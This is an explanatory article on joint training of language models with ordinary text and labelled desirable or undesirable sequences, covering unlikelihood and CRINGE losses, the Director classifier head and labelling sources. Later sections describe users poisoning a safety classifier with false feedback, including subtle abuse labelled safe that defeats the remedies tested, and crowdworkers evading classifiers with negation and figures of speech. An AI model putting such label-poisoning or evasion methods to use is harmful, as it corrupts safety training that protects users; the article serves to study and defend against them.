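# Training a language model jointly on ordinary text and on sequences labelled desirable or undesirable

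## What ordinary language modelling cannot learn from bad examples

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it to predict existing text, most of it from the web, one small piece at a time. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. This training gives developers no way to show the model what it should not write. The model learns to predict an abusive exchange from a web forum, or a reply that a reader has marked as contradictory, just as it learns to predict any other text.

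Joint training is meant to make bad examples useful. The model keeps learning to predict ordinary text while also learning from sequences that people or software have labelled desirable or undesirable. A labelled sequence can be a whole text, or a span or single token within it.

### Tokens, logits and the language-modelling loss

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the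 phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the total is fixed, a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

Training also needs a number for how badly a prediction went. The language-modelling loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as that token's probability approaches zero. For a whole text the losses add up:

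L(text) = − Σ log P(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Suppose a training corpus contains the three-token sentence "You are worthless". The invented probabilities below compare a model before and after some training on sentences like it. All logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.10 | 2.303 |
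| are | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| worthless | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Total | | 6.908 | | 4.605 |
| Average per token | | 2.303 | | 1.535 |

Researchers usually report the exponential of the average loss per token, called perplexity. Here perplexity falls from 10 to about 4.6. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

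### Why every training text becomes a text to imitate

The loss improved during the training shown in the table only because the model became ten times as likely to finish "You are" with "worthless".

This result does not depend on the invented numbers. Each training step moves every logit slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) give the formula for that direction in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. For a token with current probability *p*, the push on its logit is 1 − *p* if it came next in the text and −*p* if it did not. "Worthless" has probability 0.02, so the push on its logit is +0.98. Because 1 − *p* is never negative, the push never lowers the logit of the token in the text, whatever that token is. Labelling the sentence would change nothing, because the formula has no term for a label. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues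 (2022) write in *The Cringe Loss* that standard training "treats all training data as positive examples".

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus a varying share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity test sets and used an automatic rating service to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. With 4chan at 10% of the training data, the score rose from 41.40 to 49.50 on ToxiGen and from 31.15 to 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts. The two models performed almost identically on ordinary web text, with average losses of 2.60 and 2.62 (perplexities of roughly 13.5 and 13.7).

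A smaller amount of toxic text late in training has a similar effect. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, repeated the last four billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training and replaced about 5% of them with Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. The model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture produced significantly more toxic output than any other version they tested. Perplexity alone would not have revealed the change, since the model scored 10.83 on unseen text from the original corpus, compared with 10.82 for a version whose added Reddit text included only the non-toxic sentences.

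Contradiction is a harder case because a contradicting sentence can look very much like a consistent one. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) took a dialogue model whose perplexity of 11.4 matched the best systems of the time, and measured the probability it assigned to various second utterances after a first. Contradicting utterances had a perplexity of 12.5, while neutral ones, which neither followed from the first utterance nor conflicted with it, had a perplexity of 36.7. Given one of each, the model rated the neutral utterance as more probable only 18% of the time. After a speaker who enjoys watching baseball but does not like running, it also gave "I love running" a lower perplexity than "I despise running". The researchers thought the likely reason was that a contradiction shares many words with the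 sentence it contradicts, and the model could not judge coherence. Unlike the 4chan experiment, this one did not add bad text to the training data, so it shows that a model can fit human conversation well and still assign high probability to contradictions. Adding the contradicting pairs as ordinary text would lower their perplexity further.

Some faults also arise without bad documents in the training data. Welleck and colleagues found that when a conventionally trained model always chose its most probable token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They blame the training objective, which optimises the whole probability distribution and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first. It also scores only the next token after a passage from the training text, so the loss doesn't include errors that build up as the model continues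 its own writing. They show that changing the objective reduces the repetition, which is good reason to think the objective matters a lot, though they leave room for other causes, such as the network's architecture.

Developers filter undesirable text out of their training data, which helps to a degree. But filtering cannot fix repetition, where there is no bad text to delete, and it can cause other problems. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on toxicity-filtered data are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity, and that the filters wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. In the Reddit experiment, exposure to non-toxic sentences alone did not improve the model's ability to recognise toxic ones. In the 4chan experiment, researchers weakly adjusted the models' internal activations to steer them away from toxic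 output. The model trained with 10% 4chan data was then less toxic than the clean model, scoring 16.25 on ToxiGen compared with 36.30. Both experiments used models of about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the best share of toxic data may well differ in larger ones. Even so, the results support *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which argues that undesirable text should stay in the training data and that the training objective should discourage the model from imitating it.

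### Adding a second loss

The general form of the joint loss is a weighted sum:

L = L(ordinary text) + *w* × L(labelled sequences)

The first term is the language-modelling loss from above. The second is a loss on the labelled sequences, and its form depends on the method. The number *w* is the training weight, which the papers write as γ or α. Setting *w* to zero gives ordinary training.

The second term teaches the model what to avoid, so on undesirable text it has to move in the opposite direction from the language-modelling loss. One simple choice is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to an undesirable token. In the table above, as the probability of "worthless" rises from 0.02 to 0.20, this penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.22, while the language-modelling loss on the same token falls.

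The first loss, on ordinary text, keeps the model fluent. A penalty on the token "worthless" lowers its probability but doesn't specify which of the many other tokens in the vocabulary should become more likely. Ordinary text supplies that information, and there is far more of it than labelled text. Li, Roller and colleagues first trained their dialogue model on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit, but had only about 110,000 contradicting pairs for the second loss. Because the two losses train the same network, or most of it, training on the small labelled set can build on what the network has already learned from the large one. The two aims can also conflict because they share a network, and the training weight then determines how much one is sacrificed for the other.

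In that experiment, adding the second loss raised the perplexity of contradicting utterances from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The model now preferred a neutral utterance to a contradicting one 78% of the time. The gain was smaller with whole conversations as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model still preferred the contradiction to a neutral reply in about three out of ten comparisons.

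Researchers use the labels in four main ways:

- A classifier head is a second output layer that estimates whether each possible next token would keep the text desirable.
- A penalty on undesirable tokens works through the existing output layer and pushes their probabilities or logits down.
- Control tokens are special tokens in the training text that state its label, so that a developer can later supply the "desirable" one to ask for text of that kind.
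- Loss masking leaves undesirable tokens in the context, where they inform later predictions, but computes no loss on predicting them.

Classifier heads and penalties fit the formula directly. Loss masking fits it as a limiting case in which the second loss is zero on every undesirable token. Control tokens need no separate loss, because the model learns the labels through ordinary prediction of text that includes them, but they belong here because they solve the same problem with the same kind of data.

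### From dialogue models to pretraining

In August 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss, the −log(1 − *p*) penalty, and applied it to repeated tokens. They needed no human labels because a program can find repetitions. Three months later, Li, Roller and colleagues extended the loss to contradictions in dialogue, for which they needed labelled data.

Two more methods came out of Meta AI in 2022. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) added a classifier head to a dialogue model and alternated between batches of ordinary and labelled text during training. Adolphs and colleagues kept the standard architecture and introduced the CRINGE loss, which pushes an undesirable token's logit below that of another token among the model's top predictions. Jason Weston co-authored all four of these papers, which partly explains why their test tasks overlap so much. Welleck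 and colleagues had trained one version of their model with the penalty from the start, but the methods in the three later papers all corrected an already trained model.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used labels from the start of training. They trained 124-million-parameter models from random initial weights on 3.32 billion tokens, with an automatic score for each sentence or line of code, and compared five objectives with ordinary training. Control tokens gave the best overall balance between avoiding undesirable text and keeping the model capable. They also matched or beat the usual approach of training on everything first and correcting the model afterwards.

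Newer work has mostly focused on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using tags on harmful passages, along with filtering and rewritten data. Wang and colleagues tested loss masking in the Reddit experiment. In September 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* combined tagging and masking by marking unsafe text with a special token and masking the loss on predicting that token. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, from the same month, compared masking the loss on unreliable tokens with flagging them for the predictions that follow.

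Good and bad examples are now most familiar from preference optimisation, which happens late in training. Each training example has a context and two possible continuations, one accepted and one rejected, usually by people, and the model learns to produce the accepted one. These labels are relative, so a rejected answer may still be acceptable. As Adolphs and colleagues observe of ranked responses in general, the candidates may also all be responses that nobody wanted.

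## How sequences come to be labelled desirable or undesirable

The second loss in joint training needs labelled text. The labels can come from people, from simple rules that a program applies, or from models trained on human labels. The source matters because the model learns whatever is in the labels, including mistakes.

### Comments and conversations judged by paid annotators

Much of the work on toxicity uses comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about changes to articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid online crowdworkers to judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments did, too few to learn from, so they added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

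At least ten people judged each comment, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.45, similar to the values found in other studies of abusive language. A majority vote, the usual way to combine such judgements into one label, treats a comment that six out of ten people found abusive the same as one that all ten did. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of annotators as the label, so that seven votes out of ten became 0.7. With these labels, their best classifier was better even at predicting the majority's view. The chance that it scored a random attack above a random harmless comment rose from 95.9% to 96.6%.

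Later work mostly went back to yes-or-no labels. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used a version of the Wikipedia data labelled with six kinds of toxicity and merged them into one "offensive" class, which covered about a tenth of the comments. They suspected that a classifier trained on such data would be easy to fool, so they asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier labelled safe but that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger online. They retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the exercise, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds.

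Workers who wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat used profanity in 18.2% of them. In the three adversarial rounds, where workers had to get messages past a classifier, they used it in 1.2% to 2.6%. They turned instead to negation and to figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Dinan and colleagues tested classifiers trained on each kind of message using F1, which balances missed offences against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. On the adversarial messages, a classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages.

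People wrote all of that text, but a developer of a dialogue model mainly needs labels on what the model writes. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers chatted with a bot, tried to make it say something offensive, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset they produced has 5,784 conversations, with 78,874 messages from both sides. About 39% of the messages in the training portion are offensive. Arora and colleagues trained their classifier head on this dataset, the Wikipedia comments, and the data from Dinan and colleagues. Adolphs and colleagues used the same three sources for the CRINGE loss.

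Annotators need to see the earlier conversation to spot a contradiction, because a contradictory reply conflicts with something the same speaker said before. Both teams took their contradiction labels from DECODE, a dataset introduced in *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020). It contains contradictory dialogues between two people and between people and bots. Detectors trained on DECODE did much better than detectors trained on older data, which consisted mostly of isolated sentence pairs. Detectors also did better when they compared utterances in pairs than when they processed the conversation as one block, particularly on dialogues unlike the training data.

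### Feedback from the people in the conversation

Annotators who were not part of a conversation can only guess what the user wanted, so some datasets record the user's own ratings. For the FITS dataset (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022, *Learning New Skills after Deployment*), crowdworkers asked a web-searching bot for help with a task, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs, and rated every reply. In the training data from the first round, they marked just over half of the replies as good (19,868 of 38,523).

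They also gave reasons for the bad ratings. In 5,179 cases the bot should have searched for something else, in 6,875 it should have paid more attention to what it found, and the remaining 6,601 had some other problem. A plain "undesirable" label loses this information. A fluent, sensible reply based on a bad search gets the same label as gibberish, so training discourages its wording even though the wording was not at fault. Xu, Ung and colleagues found that feedback about particular parts of the system helped more than feedback about the final reply alone, and combining the two worked best.

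Members of the public label a chatbot's replies for free, but they label few of them. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 4.0% of the larger model's replies and disliked about 3%. When crowdworkers reviewed a sample of feedback on the smaller model, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

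Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported a later, larger check in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, using the majority judgement of three crowdworkers on each reply. The results for dislikes were less encouraging.

| What the user did | Replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 82.5% |
| Liked the reply | 89.7% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% |
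| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it for another reason | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers judged about half of the disliked replies to be good, after weighting the four kinds of dislike by how often users chose them. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 79%, although the two checks covered different models and periods. Users may sometimes have been right and the crowdworkers wrong, since only the users knew what they wanted. A like hardly distinguishes a reply from one that got no reaction, because most replies were good anyway. Dislikes are more informative, but a developer who treats every disliked reply as a negative example will penalise many acceptable ones.

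### Rules, classifiers and language models as judges

Repetition can be labelled automatically. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, an older open language model, continue passages of text, and a program marked every token that belonged to a repeated n-gram, meaning a run of *n* tokens that occurs more than once. With *n* set to 3, the program marks the repeated "the cat sat" in "the cat sat and the cat sat". They tried runs of three and four tokens, and also a version that covered all lengths up to four and gave longer repeats more weight. These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they mark faults in the output of the same model that is about to be trained. However, the rule also marks necessary repeats, such as the full name of an organisation that a news story mentions twice.

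No comparable rule exists for toxicity or helpfulness, but a classifier can extend a small set of human labels to a larger set of text. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) tests this on FITS by keeping the labels on 20% of the bot's replies, treating the rest as unlabelled, and training classifiers to predict whether a user would be satisfied.

Pretraining datasets are so large that they can only be labelled automatically. Maini and colleagues wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how unsafe a text is. Text with nothing unsafe gets 0, and mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol gets 1. Stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content get 3, and hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts get 5. A text's score is the highest level that applies to any part of it.

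GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, scored a sample of web pages on this scale and gave a short reason for each score. These scores served as the reference labels. Two cheaper systems then scored the full corpus: Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model given the same written instructions, and a much smaller classifier that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the score from it. Maini and colleagues used the higher of the two scores because they cared most about not missing unsafe text. They measured agreement with GPT-4o-mini on pages they had held back, using F1 averaged over the six possible scores, with a maximum of 1.

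| Method | F1 | Share found of text scored 1 or more | Share found of text scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, an existing safety classifier | – | 10% | 26% |
| Embedding classifier | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The combined method finds nearly all the text that GPT-4o-mini rated even slightly unsafe, but an F1 of 0.36 means it often gets the exact score wrong. Many of the errors are harmless pages with scores above 0. Some rejected candidates were much worse in this respect. A version of Llama 3.1 gave a page about motorised sunglasses a score of 4, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure", and a small Qwen model gave Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for "illegal activity". All the figures in the table measure agreement with another language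 model, so they would not reveal a mistake that GPT-4o-mini makes too.

### One label for a whole sentence, or one for each word

Most of these sources give one label to a whole message, but a language model's losses apply to individual tokens, so Arora and colleagues copied each sequence's label to every token in it. To see the consequences, suppose annotators mark the reply "Your garden plan is worthless, idiot" as undesirable, and that each of its six words is one token. The probabilities are invented, and the penalty is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*).

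| Word | Copied sequence label | Span label | Token label | Probability *p* | Penalty if marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | bad | – | – | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| garden | bad | – | – | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| plan | bad | – | – | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| is | bad | – | – | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| worthless | bad | bad | – | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| idiot | bad | bad | bad | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Total penalty | 0.890 | 0.030 | 0.020 | | |

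Copying the sequence's label to every token puts about 97% of the penalty on the four harmless words, and more than three quarters on "is" alone. This happens because the penalty grows with a token's probability, and the harmless words in an insult tend to be the more predictable ones. Span and token labels limit the penalty to the offensive words.

Copying a sequence's label to every token does less damage in practice than this single sentence suggests. "Is" also appears in desirable sequences and in ordinary text, and training on those raises its probability again, while "idiot" appears mostly in undesirable sequences. For a classifier, copied labels even make sense, because they train it to estimate from the words so far whether the text will turn out to be undesirable. After "Your garden plan is", the right estimate is "probably not", and a classifier will learn this from enough examples.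 In a toxic reply that Arora and colleagues analysed, the classifier head gave its lowest ratings to the offensive tokens, although its training labels for toxicity had been copied from whole sequences. Averaging over examples works less well when labelled data is scarce, or when a harmless word, such as the name of an ethnic group that is often a target of abuse, occurs mainly in undesirable text.

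Finer labels also have drawbacks. For *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), 40 students highlighted the parts of Wikipedia comments that they considered personal attacks. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether a comment contained an attack and 0.41 on which words belonged to it, partly because they differed over whether to include articles and adverbs. In the example above, reasonable people could disagree about "worthless", which describes the plan and not the person. Some faults also can't be traced to particular words. No word in "I love running" is wrong by itself, but the sentence is a contradiction if the speaker said the opposite earlier. It is more natural to label the whole reply for contradiction, whereas token labels suit repetition because a rule can place them exactly.

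### Generating, labelling and retraining

A fixed dataset contains the mistakes of whoever, or whatever, wrote it. Once training has removed those mistakes from a model, the dataset has little left to teach, although the model may still make others. Adolphs and colleagues therefore collect new examples from the model as training goes on:

1. Train a classifier on the original desirable and undesirable examples.
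2. Train the language model on the labelled data, with the language-modelling loss on desirable sequences and the CRINGE loss on undesirable ones.
3. Have the model write new replies to the contexts in the original training set.
4. Label each reply with the classifier and add it to the dataset, whether good or bad.
5. Return to step 2 with the larger dataset.

They found that running the training step just twice could improve results considerably. People could do the labelling in step 4, but a classifier is faster and cheaper. Other projects have used people in similar loops. Dinan and colleagues had workers attack each retrained classifier, and Xu, Ung and colleagues gave their improved models back to crowdworkers to collect the second round of FITS.

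In the automatic loop, any text that the classifier wrongly accepts becomes a desirable example, and the model learns to produce more of it. Ordinary testing may not expose this problem. In the toxicity experiment, Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier to label the model's replies and to measure the final model's safety, so a good result partly reflects how closely the model had fitted that classifier. Their method also scored better in a check with an unrelated toxicity-scoring service.

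### Which bad examples teach the most

The loop collects bad replies that the model itself considers likely. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, offer evidence that such plausible mistakes are the most useful kind. They made two copies of Mistral-7B, an open language model. One copy learned from school science questions paired with correct answers, and the other from the same questions paired with wrong answers. Both used the ordinary language-modelling loss, so the second copy learned to imitate mistakes. To choose among the options in a test question, the combined system, called Likra, computes

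score(answer) = log P(answer | question, correct-answer copy) − log P(answer | question, wrong-answer copy)

and picks the option with the highest score. An answer does well if the first copy finds it likely and the second does not. Because the copies are separate, the researchers could change the number and type of wrong answers while leaving the correct ones alone.

On a set of 1,172 test questions, the original model got 60.0% right. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66.3%, and Likra reached 81.2%. Likra's accuracy jumped by nearly 15 percentage points when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Likra did almost as well when the first copy was the original model with no further training. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same pattern, with 52.2% before training, 54.9% after training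 on correct answers alone and 73.2% with Likra.

Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", one of the wrong options for that question. An irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements", taken from another science question, and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano", taken from a different test. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%, more than training on correct answers alone achieved.

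A few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers helped it to separate true statements from merely plausible ones. Part of the gain might instead come from the second copy learning how examiners phrase wrong options, since the training and test questions come from the same kind of exam. That would not explain why unrelated answers helped, but it could account for some of the advantage of near misses. Likra also only chooses between given answers and can't easily write text, so the size of its gains is weak evidence of what a joint loss would achieve. Still, the ranking of the examples supports adversarial collection and the use of a model's own mistakes, both of which yield bad text that looks acceptable at first.

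### Users who give false feedback

The label errors discussed so far were honest mistakes, but some users of a public chatbot mislead it on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm such users can do in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took correctly labelled messages from Dinan and colleagues, divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each, and falsified the labels of half the users in various ways. They then trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on clean data.

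When all users were honest, the classifier had an error rate of 4% on the test. The error rate rose to 31% when half the users gave the opposite of the correct label 80% of the time. The researchers tried several remedies. Most begin by training classifiers on part of the data and comparing their predictions with the users' labels on the rest. A developer can then drop each message whose label disagrees with the prediction, drop every message from users who disagree too often, or combine the two by removing the worst users entirely and only the suspicious messages from everyone else.

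| Remedy | Users who flip labels | Users who call everything safe | Users who label at random | Users who send only subtle abuse and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Drop exactly the false labels | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The last row shows the best that any such remedy could do, because it relies on knowing which labels are false. Dropping both kinds of suspicious data comes fairly close to this in three of the four columns. This works because people who give false feedback tend to do so repeatedly, so a user's other messages help to identify a doubtful one. When everyone is honest, dropping the data raises the error rate only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

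The final column is the exception. There, dishonest users submitted only unsafe messages without obvious signs of abuse and labelled them all safe. No remedy improved on doing nothing, and most made the results worse. Under this attack, the data contains few or no correctly labelled messages of that type, so the classifiers meant to catch the false labels have learned from those same labels. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic form of attack. The exact error rates will not carry over to a real service, because their training sets were deliberately tiny and they made the pessimistic assumption that half of all users are dishonest. In a smaller test on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, considering a user's other messages again made it easier to identify bad ones.

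Xu, Ju and colleagues later faced the problem of unreliable user feedback in about 227,000 conversations that members of the public had with BlenderBot 3 between August and November 2022. They treated about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the liked replies in these conversations to be good, compared with 91.7% in the others. The team trained a model on the crowdworkers' judgements and the users' feedback, then used that model's labels, rather than the users' ratings, for training with the CRINGE loss. This reintroduces paid annotation, but only for a few tens of thousands of the more than five million messages.

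### Labels that penalise a dialect

Comparing users with one another identifies those who disagree with the majority, but it doesn't help when the majority shares a prejudice. Adolphs and colleagues warn that a model trained on human feedback will inherit the biases of the people who gave the feedback. The best-documented case is African American English, which both human annotators and automatic filters flag too often.

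In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested several methods that use such labels to train or steer language models away from toxic text. The methods reduced the models' ability to predict African American English and text that mentions minority groups more than their ability to predict other text. The researchers attributed this to the toxicity datasets, in which harmless features of the dialect and the names of minority groups often occur in text labelled toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reported a similar loss in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They also found that human raters often disagreed when the automatic classifier labelled a strongly detoxified model's output toxic. Copying labels from sequences to tokens could plausibly add to the problem, since every word of a wrongly flagged sentence then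 counts as undesirable.

One remedy is to change the instructions to annotators. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, and the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. This helps only with new labels. For existing datasets, a developer can at least count false alarms separately for each dialect, because a classifier may agree well with its reference labels overall while making most of its mistakes on one group of speakers. Maini and colleagues report agreement only for the held-out pages as a whole.

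## A second output layer that learns the labels

Director, a model introduced by Arora and colleagues in 2022, has two output layers on top of one network. The first predicts the next token, as in any language model, and learns from ordinary text. The second learns from labelled text and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text would be desirable if that token came next. To generate text, the model multiplies the two layers' outputs for each token and rescales the products to add up to one.

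*Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I like sports, but dislike". The first layer assigns probabilities of 0.25 to "sports", 0.22 to "you" and 0.20 to "the". "Sports" would contradict the first half of the sentence, and "you" would make it an insult. The second layer scores both at 0.05 and "the" at 0.99. Multiplying the two layers' values gives 0.0125 for "sports", 0.011 for "you" and 0.198 for "the", so "the" moves from third place to first.

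### Why the two numbers are multiplied

The product comes from Bayes' rule. A language model estimates P(token | past), the probability of a token given all the text so far. A developer who wants only desirable text needs P(token | past, desirable) instead. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(token | past, desirable) = P(token and desirable | past) / P(desirable | past)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the token comes next, times the probability that the text is desirable if it does:

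P(token | past, desirable) = P(token | past) × P(desirable | past and token) / P(desirable | past)

The bottom of the fraction is the same for every candidate token. A program can therefore leave it out and rescale at the end, which gives

P(token | past, desirable) ∝ P(token | past) × P(desirable | past and token)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An ordinary language model supplies the first factor, and a classifier has to supply the second.

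Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had already used this equation to steer a language model with a separate classifier. They stress that the second factor is a forecast about the finished text. In one of their tests, a program had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear" but leaves one syllable for "clear". Director's classifier makes the same kind of forecast when it learns from sequence labels copied to each token, but with token labels it rates only the token itself.

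If both factors were exact, this rule would work perfectly for whole texts. Multiplying the full equation over all the tokens of a text makes each step's denominator cancel against the classifier's estimate from the step before. What remains is

P(text | desirable) = P(text) × P(desirable | text) / P(desirable | prompt)

The program would then write each desirable text as often as the language model does, apart from rescaling, and never write an undesirable one.

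Real estimates fall short of this, partly because the two factors should describe the same body of text but can be learned from different ones. In the toxicity experiment, the first layer learned from Reddit conversations and the second mostly from Wikipedia comments and crowdworkers' messages. A classifier's estimates depend on the share of undesirable text in its training data, and that share can be quite different on Reddit. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch in their poetry test by training the classifiers on 10 million passages that the language model had written. The problem is also smaller for Director's repetition labels, which mark the model's own output.

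### One core and two heads

Most of Director is a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At each position, this shared core converts the text so far into a vector, or list of numbers. In the dialogue experiments, the whole model had about 400 million parameters and the vectors had 1,024 numbers. Twenty-two layers processed the conversation and two more produced the reply.

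Each head is a table of weights with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the vector by a token's row gives that token's logit. The language-modelling head passes its logits through a softmax, so its probabilities compete for a fixed total of one. The classifier head applies a sigmoid function to each logit separately:

sigmoid(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A logit of −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88. The results don't have to add up to a fixed total. This suits the task because many tokens are acceptable after most beginnings, and the classifier can rate all of them at 0.9 or more.

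A simpler safety head has just two outputs, safe and unsafe, for the text so far. *SafeRI* (2026) uses one in models that process both images and text. Such a head rates a token only once it is in the text, which is too late to affect the choice of that token. When the "unsafe" rating is high, SafeRI instead switches on a small set of extra weights for the steps that follow. To compare candidates in advance with a two-output head, a program would have to append each one to the text and run the network again. Director's classifier head has a row for every candidate, so it rates the whole vocabulary at once, but this requires a larger table. With vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second head adds about 51 million weights.

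### Alternating between ordinary and labelled batches

The joint loss has the general form described earlier:

L = L_LM + γ × L_class

L_LM is the language-modelling loss on ordinary text, L_class is the classification loss on labelled text, and γ is the training weight. If *q* is the probability the classifier head gives at a token that the text is desirable, the loss on that token is −log *q* when the label is "desirable" and −log(1 − *q*) when it is "undesirable". For example, when *q* is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for a "desirable" label and 1.61 for an "undesirable" one.

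The label now determines whether a training step pushes a token's classifier logit up or down. The push is 1 − *q* for a desirable label and −*q* for an undesirable one, whereas the language-modelling loss can only push the logit of a token in the text up. The loss on an undesirable token has the same form as the unlikelihood loss, but *q* measures whether the token is acceptable, while the *p* in the unlikelihood loss measures how likely it is. The language-modelling head still estimates that likelihood, and undesirable text never enters its loss, either to be imitated or to be suppressed.

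In their dialogue experiments, Arora and colleagues trained the model as follows:

1. Take a language model that has already learned from ordinary text and add a classifier head.
2. Draw a batch of ordinary text, compute the language-modelling loss and update the network.
3. Draw a batch of labelled text, compute the classification loss, multiply it by the training weight and update the network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of the two losses on held-out data stops improving.

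Both kinds of update change the core, so the classifier head can use what the core has learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and the core can adapt to the labels. However, the language-modelling head's perplexity rose slightly in some experiments, presumably because the shared core could not support both tasks quite as well as it had supported one.

The dialogue model takes a conversation and a reply, but most of the labelled safety examples were single messages. Arora and colleagues used each message as both the conversation and the reply, which worked better on held-out data than leaving the conversation empty or keeping only the examples with several turns. It also meant that during training the core could process an entire insult as context before the classifier rated the insult's first word. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise replies that copy an offensive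 message. That helps when the test consists of answering offensive messages, but it is not quite the forecast that the derivation requires.

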